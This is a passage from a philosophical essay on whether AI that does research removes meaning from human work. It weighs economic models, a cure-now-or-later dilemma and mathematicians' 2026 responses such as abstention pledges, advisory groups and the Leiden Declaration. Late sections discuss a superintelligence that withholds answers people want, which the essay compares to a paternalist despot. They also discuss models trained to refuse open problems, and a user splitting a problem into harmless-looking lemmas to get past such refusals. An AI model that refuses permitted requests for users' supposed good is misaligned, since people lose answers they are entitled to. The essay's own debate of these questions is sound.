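Gans's model, in which a machine can remove the meaning from a job without replacing the worker, comes closer to Aaronson's complaint. In the model, people who valued making a difference accepted lower pay for it, so once the machine exists, employers have to pay more to fill the same job. A machine that was too expensive to compete with workers at the old wage may then be cheap enough to replace them.

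Gans also finds that markets can direct invention badly. A developer sets its machine's price against the cost of hiring a person, which has risen because the invention made the job less meaningful. Developers may therefore prefer to automate meaningful, lower-paid work over duller work. Using profits to weigh gains against losses can mislead, because part of the profit can come from the loss of meaning.

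Another questionable assumption is that people and machines make the same things. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers a case where they don't, in which people get utility of 10(1 − e^(−K)) from things machines make and 1 − e^(−L) from things people make. Machines alone could then bring someone's utility close to 10, while human work could never add more than 1.

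Suppose the amount of human work, L, stays at 1. Labour's share of income is about 9% when K is also 1, and about 99% when K reaches 10. By then machine-made goods are so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, and people spend nearly all their income on the few things that only humans make, such as live concerts. But those things provide only about 6% of their well-being. Wages could therefore be very high even when human work was hardly needed, and a society could mistake them for evidence that people were still needed.

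The largest omission from the August model is longer life. Its people consume more but don't live any longer, and extra consumption is a poor substitute for more years with family. Suppose the model's utility measured the quality of each year, with zero being no better than death. In the worst case in the table, with A at 10, quality falls to less than 4% of what it was. But if people lived another 1,400 years instead of 40, they would still get about 30% more in total. With a 3% discount rate, the answer reverses, and they would need at least 56% of the old quality to come out ahead. Few people would accept either result on the arithmetic alone, and a life at 4% of its former quality sounds like a bad trade.

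### A cure now or in thirty years

The models compare whole economies, which makes them hard to test against moral judgement. A single choice is easier to think about. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 25 years. AI can supply a safe cure this year. If it doesn't, 5,000 researchers will find the same cure in thirty years, and it will be the great achievement of their lives.

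Waiting for the researchers to find the cure would mean three million more deaths, or 600 for each researcher. If all goods can be measured on a common scale, which is an assumption of the models, each researcher would have to gain something worth 15,000 years of life from finding the cure to make up for those deaths. No plausible account of achievement makes it that valuable. Lederman's charge of narcissism is a fair one to make against anyone who would choose to wait.

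The common scale works poorly when a benefit is spread thinly over many people. Suppose everyone on Earth would be a little prouder if people found the cure instead of AI, but three million more people would die as a result. Those deaths would mean 75 million lost years of life, or about three and a half days for each of the eight billion people on Earth. If the pride was worth four days of life to each person, then by this scale we should let the three million die.

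Most people would find that monstrous. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an example of the same problem in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An engineer is trapped in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought we should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

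Scanlon's reasoning supports taking the cure, but it can also support someone who loses out because of AI. If a machine's answer would spare a billion people a moment's annoyance but take away the eel biologist's chance to finish thirty years of work, adding everything up on a common scale might let the annoyance outweigh her loss. Anyone who sides with Scanlon's engineer has some reason to side with the biologist too, although the engineer is in pain and the biologist has no right to be the one who answers the question.

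### Goods with no common unit

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that we can compare things without a common unit. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other. They don't seem exactly equal either, because then a slightly more creative Michelangelo would have to be more creative than Mozart, and that doesn't seem right. But the two still seem comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter, and if we improve the painter a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that some tiny step makes the comparison impossible.

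Chang answers that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", which is different from being better, worse or equal. Two things on a par can be compared, but neither is better, and a small improvement to either may not change that.

Her view doesn't support delaying the cure. Even without a common unit, a very great good of one kind can clearly outweigh a lesser good of another, as Mozart outranks the bad painter. So even if discovery and health are incommensurable, not every choice between them is a matter of taste. Three million lives clearly outweigh the achievements of 5,000 researchers.

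Parity matters more when less is at stake. If the disease only caused an itch for a few days each spring, a cure from an AI now and a discovery by biologists in thirty years might be on a par. Making the itch slightly worse wouldn't necessarily make the AI's cure the better choice. Chang thinks people facing such a choice can commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. One country might leave the itch to its biologists while its neighbour took the cure, and neither would be making a mistake.

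If Chang is right, the August model is also too precise. It assumes that every mixture of wealth and mattering is better than, worse than or exactly as good as every other, so it yields a single best level of automation. With parity, there could be a wide range of levels, none better than the others, with clearly worse ones on either side.

### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen's "Rescuing Conservatism", published after his death in 2009, argues that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it, even if we could replace it with something a little better. Someone who would burn a good painting to get a slightly finer one cares about the amount of beauty in the world but doesn't value the painting itself. Cohen had used the same eraser for decades and wouldn't have wanted a better one in its place.

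Bostrom and Ord's reversal test treats an unexplained preference for the way things are as a likely bias. Cohen's view gives an answer to this test, because he thought that valuing existing things includes having some preference for them. A mathematician could admit that she wouldn't create human mathematics if it had never existed and machines already did the work, but still want to keep it now that people have practised it for thousands of years.

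But the people who will die of the disease over the next thirty years are also valuable in the way Cohen had in mind, since nobody thinks that a new and slightly happier person makes up for a death. His principle therefore gives us a reason to save them as well as a reason to keep human research going, and the reason to save them is much stronger. Cohen also never claimed that existing things should always be kept, and he did not want to conserve injustice.

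Medical research is valuable partly because researchers care about patients and would drop a favourite theory to help them. If they kept a cure off the market to continue their tradition, they would also damage the tradition itself. Mathematics is a better case for Cohen's view, since a mathematician can leave a conjecture open for another thirty years without betraying anybody.

Cohen's reason also weakens over time, because it applies to people who already have a practice and are deciding whether to give it up. Someone born in 2300, long after the last human biologist retired, would have no such practice to keep. If that person still lacks something, it must be because discovery or being needed is good in itself, not because people once had it.

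### Regretting the right choice

Bernard Williams's "Ethical Consistency" (1965) helps explain how someone could take the cure without hesitation and still be sorry. Williams compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If you think a shop is open and find it shut, you give up the belief and don't miss it. But if you want to spend the evening with two friends in different cities, choosing one doesn't stop you wanting to see the other. Williams thought obligations are more like desires. An obligation you don't act on can remain after you decide, and you may reasonably regret not meeting it even if you are sure you did the right thing.

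His most extreme example was Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon might be certain he had acted for the best and still lie awake at night over what he had done to her.

Williams's point applies here in a milder form, because taking the cure, unlike killing a daughter, would wrong nobody. The fact that three million lives matter more doesn't mean the researchers' achievement would have been worthless, so a researcher could be delighted by the cure and still be sorry that she hadn't found it.

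However, regret isn't good evidence that something valuable has been lost. A retired general may miss war without having lost anything valuable. Williams explains how a loss could remain after the right choice, but we first need another reason to think there was a loss, such as Bradford's account of achievement or Lederman's account of service. Someone who thinks that only results matter can accept everything Williams wrote about obligations and still say that the researcher's sadness is no better evidence of a loss than the general's.

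Something could make up for a loss even if the regret lasts, although Scripter thinks nothing could make up for some losses of meaning. A couple who move abroad for a better life may miss their old street for forty years and still be much happier. On Lederman's view, the researcher could be like them.

People would repeatedly have to choose between letting AI solve a problem and leaving it to human researchers, with fewer unsolved problems left each time. Suppose AI had cured every disease except a rare one that killed 12 people a year. Letting AI cure this one too would be a greater loss to human discovery than letting it cure the first, because people would have no diseases left to cure for themselves. But if the disease were left to human researchers for thirty years, 360 people would die, and it is hard to imagine justifying that to any of them on the grounds that humanity needed one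 more discovery.

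## Whether human roles could be kept on purpose

Hardly anyone would reserve a fatal disease for human researchers so they could get the credit for curing it. But open problems in pure mathematics rarely hurt anyone, and in 2026 thousands of mathematicians signed statements defending a place for people in the subject. Some promised not to use AI, and others asked companies to hold back. Broader proposals include slowing the technology down or building systems that leave people's problems for them to solve.

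### Refusing to use AI

A mathematician can give up AI without anyone's permission. Peter Scholze has done so, and according to Xena, he told a panel at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that he would "die on that hill". He is a prominent member of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which started in September 2026. AHM's main goal is to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies", according to its founding announcement, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026).

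AHM's members promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical texts, including lecture notes and referee reports. According to AHM's *Members*, they can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members don't prompt AI to find proofs, explore examples or pose research questions. AHM had 1,008 members on 21 October, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). Buzzard found that people join for several reasons, including worry about AI's effect on the planet. But AHM also says that standing by colleagues who avoid AI affirms "the inherent value of human mathematics", a claim that human mathematics has value beyond its usefulness.

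On Bradford's theory, abstaining from AI protects achievement, but it does little for priority or being needed, because the 654 people who abstain can't stop others from giving their problem to a machine. The burden falls mainly on the young. A Fields medallist can publish slowly without risking their career, but a postdoc competing for jobs against people who use AI may not be able to.

One critic of AI, Weinreich, wants mathematics departments to reserve posts for people who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. This would be a little like drug-tested weightlifting, where competitors only have to beat each other, except that no test can show whether a mathematician consulted ChatGPT at home. Windows on Theory also asks whether AI-free papers could cite results that did use AI. Suppose a number theorist has proved a result that assumes the Riemann hypothesis.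 Since November she has been able to drop that assumption by citing Alpöge's proof. If the rules forbade the citation, she would have to write as though the hypothesis were still unproved. Allowing it seems more sensible, because her argument would still be her own.

### Asking companies to hold back

Other mathematicians wanted the companies to change. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026), warning that AI companies' aims had diverged from those of mathematicians. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members have no power over any company's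 decisions. One member, Martin Hairer, says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer 2026) that they are unpaid and free to say what they like in public as long as they keep confidences.

By then, a model that OpenAI began training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The group, AGMAI, asked mathematicians how the company should release the results and received over 600 replies. Its recommendations, published on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), begin by asking AI companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". But AGMAI wanted companies to release any significant results they already had as soon as possible, with readable proofs, credit for earlier ideas, and a count of the comparable problems the models had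 failed to solve. It also wanted them to fund people's work to understand the results, with existing non-profit institutions distributing the money so that the companies didn't direct the work.

OpenAI followed some of this advice when it released its 372 results on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* described how the company had obtained them and promised to fund workshops. But OpenAI put the results in its own GitHub repository, although AGMAI had asked for one that no AI company controlled. It also said it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics. AHM (2026) replied the next day that OpenAI had ignored the central premise of the advice, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more discoveries. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to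 organise groups to understand them (OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Anthropic also continued, with Alpöge using internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The companies were more willing to pay. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged $5 million, although 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share includes computing and access to Claude. The foundation manages the grants, much as AGMAI had recommended.

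Divided among the October results alone, $15 million is about $40,000 per result, many times the cost of the computing that found them. Understanding the results evidently costs more than finding them, and people still have a lot left to understand. Justin Solomon, an engineering dean at MIT, gave up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages. But the money pays for the role that many early-career mathematicians rejected in the MIT students' survey.

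If every company had stopped, mathematicians would have kept the chance to solve the big problems first, at least until the models went on sale. OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind the October results. After that, a single customer could use it to solve a big problem before mathematicians do. Shanmu Jin, the medical resident who solved Crouzeix's conjecture, used ChatGPT. AGMAI objected partly because other scientists couldn't use the companies' best models. Releasing the models would address that part of the objection, but it wouldn't make mathematicians any more needed.

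Baker quotes another argument for restraint from Tao. In pure mathematics, people mostly pose problems because trying to solve them has tended to develop the field, and seldom because they badly want the answer. If AI solves a problem too early, the result can be "a net negative" for progress. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He notes that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and thinks a community of mathematicians can interpret an AI's proof in the same way. Tao's argument gets some support from foliations, a field that mathematicians left after Thurston's early theorems. In a few years we should be able to see whether they have also left the areas whose open problems AI solved in 2026.

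### Rules for the profession

Mathematicians had begun to agree on rules for themselves before most of these results appeared. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) came out on 2 June, after a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it and about 4,400 people have signed it. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, find and credit the people whose ideas an AI drew on, and take responsibility for what they publish. It also asks them to give credit only to people, and to consider whether preserving the subject's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results".

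Most of this would be easy to do, and journals and professional societies could enforce much of it. But giving credit only to people protects less than it seems to. If a journal printed Alpöge's name alone above the Riemann proof, readers would know who was answerable for mistakes, but Alpöge still wouldn't be the source of any idea that came from Claude. The declaration replies that AI "does not replace" the collective human labour behind a result. Like Danaher and Nyholm's suggestion about teams, this spreads the achievement over so many people that each has very little of it.

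The declaration also defends mathematicians' freedom to choose their own questions. It warns that people may come to favour questions that AI can handle over those that experts would consider deeper. If mathematicians kept choosing the questions, they would still have some part in shaping their subject's history, even if machines found all the answers. But Alper and colleagues admit that mathematicians have no role in companies' decisions comparable to their standing in universities and public policy. For example, mathematicians can't decide what OpenAI's model tries next, although they can decide what to teach and publish.

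Tao wants mathematicians to use what influence they have. He told New Scientist that they couldn't just passively prove theorems and would have to "organise, become activists, get a little political" (quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*).

Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, complains that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. This criticism is serious if understanding is all that matters, because journals and peer review are only ways to get it, and there might be better ones. Steven Strogatz might answer that the culture is worth keeping for its own sake, since he values belonging to a conversation that goes back to Archimedes.

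### Slowing AI down

In *All Play and No Work?*, O'Brien goes well beyond mathematics, concluding that the threat to meaningful work gives people a prima facie reason to slow the development of AI. A prima facie reason has some weight, but a stronger reason can outweigh it. For example, if you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, you have a reason to go, but you should break the promise if a neighbour needs driving to hospital.

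This conclusion fits O'Brien's claim that the mere existence of capable AI undermines the value of research and art. If O'Brien is right, Scholze's refusal to use AI does very little to protect the value of his work, because the systems exist anyway. People who think Scholze's proofs are still full achievements have less reason to slow AI and more reason to let mathematicians choose whether to use it.

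A delay would postpone the loss without preventing it. If AI that could do everything arrived in 2045 instead of 2035, people would be needed for ten more years. That could be long enough for a biologist to solve the problem she is working on or for a truck driver to reach retirement, but people born after 2045 would gain almost nothing.

The harm from slowing AI depends on what else is delayed. If slowing it for one year held back treatments that would have prevented one in a hundred of the world's deaths, roughly 610,000 more people would die. O'Brien's reason is too weak to justify that on its own, but it could tip a close decision or add to the case made by people who want to slow AI because they think it is dangerous. The reason is stronger when applied to particular products, since a company could hold back a system for writing novels without causing any deaths.

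Rival companies and governments would also have to slow down together. Even if a middle level of automation were best, as in the August model, a country that stopped there would have to persuade the others to stop too.

### A superintelligence that stays out of the way

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky proposes designing superintelligence so that it doesn't push people aside, rather than giving it up. He thinks the first one should be "knowably nonsentient", meaning that its builders could be sure it had no experiences and wasn't a person, because creating a new kind of sentient mind can't be undone and he doesn't want to make that decision for everyone else. Existing people could grow more intelligent at a pace that was good for them, and decide later whether to create Minds. In the meantime, superintelligences should stay off the playing field where people live and compete. His alternative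 is to design human-level minds with different emotions, so that they don't need to be needed.

A superintelligence that wasn't a person might not become the main character of history, but that alone wouldn't ensure that people were still needed. A calculator has no experiences, yet it would have made William Shanks's hand calculation of pi unnecessary. The system would also have to leave some problems for people to solve. Yudkowsky complains that the Minds, the AIs in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, tell people how to get what they want and never say, "No, you figure out how to do it yourself."

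He makes an exception for emergencies because he thinks people who need rescue should get it as fast as possible. Cancer surely counts, but a couple's infertility or a farmer's exhausted soil is a less clear case. A superintelligence's refusal would also bind everybody who wanted an answer, while Scholze's binds only himself. If most of them objected, a superintelligence that kept refusing for their own good would be uncomfortably like Mill's good despot.

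A gentler version would be for AI to give hints instead of answers. The PhD student who was stuck on a lemma could have asked ChatGPT for a simpler case to try first, without needing anyone else to agree. The student would have taken longer, but might have found the proof and understood it better. Good supervisors already teach this way. Josephine Yu, a colleague of Baker's, says that graduate students "need time and space to struggle", and hints leave them more of both than answers do.

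Hints work best when the purpose is to learn. A student who can always ask for another hint will eventually have the whole proof. In research, the student would also know that the machine could have provided the result at any time.

### Answers that people choose not to have

Suppose the company whose AI solved the eel problem had kept the answer secret so that the biologist could finish her work, and she had found it herself seven years later. Fisheries managers would have learned the answer from her, so in one sense they would have needed her, but only because the company had withheld it. If she found out, she might feel like a climber who learns that a friend promised to be sad unless she climbed Everest, just to give her a reason to climb it.

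Every attempt to protect needed work runs into some form of this difficulty. One of Yudkowsky's readers described his proposal as a computer that "can but will not" make all human efforts superfluous. Once people hold an answer back, anyone who looks for it is overcoming an unnecessary obstacle, as Suits's golfers do. The biologist is worse off than a golfer in one respect, because golfers accept the obstacle themselves and nobody needs the ball to go in the hole. She never agreed to the sealed file, and eels that the managers could have saved would die while she worked. The company would have turned her research into something like a game while the problem remained just as serious.

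AGMAI's recommendations avoid the worst of this. AGMAI asked companies not to give advanced problems to their private models, and to publish quickly whatever those models had already found. If no machine has worked on a question, no file already holds the answer, so a person who finds it is the first to do so.

The proof would also take as much effort as it always had, and six people who spent a winter on it would still come to understand it together. Yu says that when she does research she feels part of "a slowly unfolding story" of people developing mathematics over thousands of years, and that story could continue. Protecting something on purpose doesn't make it fake, either. A conjecture that companies leave alone is still unproved, just as a forest is still a forest after a government decides not to log it.

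This is a good reply about priority, effort and shared understanding, but a weaker one about being needed. OpenAI says that its average October result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If an answer is that easy to get, people depend on a mathematician only for as long as they choose to. She would be like a grandmother whose family could order Christmas dinner but asks her to cook it. They want her to cook but don't need her to. Many grandmothers wouldn't mind that, but if Cordasco and Véliz are right about self-esteem, many workers would.

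### Why mathematics can wait and medicine can't

Of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, 68 were still unresolved in early December 2026. If AI companies left all of them to people for thirty years, probably nobody would die as a direct result. The delay would mainly hurt people who wanted to know the answers, such as a 75-year-old mathematician who might not live to see them. Some of the answers might also turn out to be useful, as number theory did long after Hardy wrote about it.

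The Leiden Declaration explains that mathematics attracts AI companies because a computer can check formal proofs without human help, which gives them almost unlimited feedback for training general-purpose models. The companies often assume that skill at proving theorems will carry over to other kinds of reasoning. If it does, keeping AI out of mathematics altogether could also slow down the systems that search for new drugs. But companies could train models on problems already solved, or on new ones generated by computers, and leave the famous conjectures alone.

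Making the agreement last would be harder. Every company with a strong model and every customer would have to keep to it. Companies could train their models to refuse the 68 problems, but a determined user might break one into innocent-looking lemmas and ask for each separately. Bostrom's suggestion of saving a few mysteries, like the last bottles of champagne, works only if nobody solves them, and millions of people would have access to models that could.

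Few people would want a similar agreement for 68 diseases. A woman with motor neurone disease has a much stronger claim to an answer than any mathematician has to an unsolved problem. Even Yudkowsky, who cares a great deal about people making their own destiny, wouldn't make her wait for one.

People might still have something to discover in medicine if AI supplied the treatment and researchers worked out for themselves why it worked. Similarly, fishery managers could use AI to decide when to close the eel fishery, without anyone asking it how eels navigate. The managers wouldn't need the eel biologist, but she could still be the first to explain how eels find their way.

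Something like this has happened by accident. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it works by stopping the body from making prostaglandins. Patients could relieve their headaches without knowing this, but Vane's explanation helped researchers see why small daily doses could prevent heart attacks. If a machine had found the explanation in 1930 and withheld it so that Vane could discover it, some people would have died of heart attacks that aspirin could have prevented.
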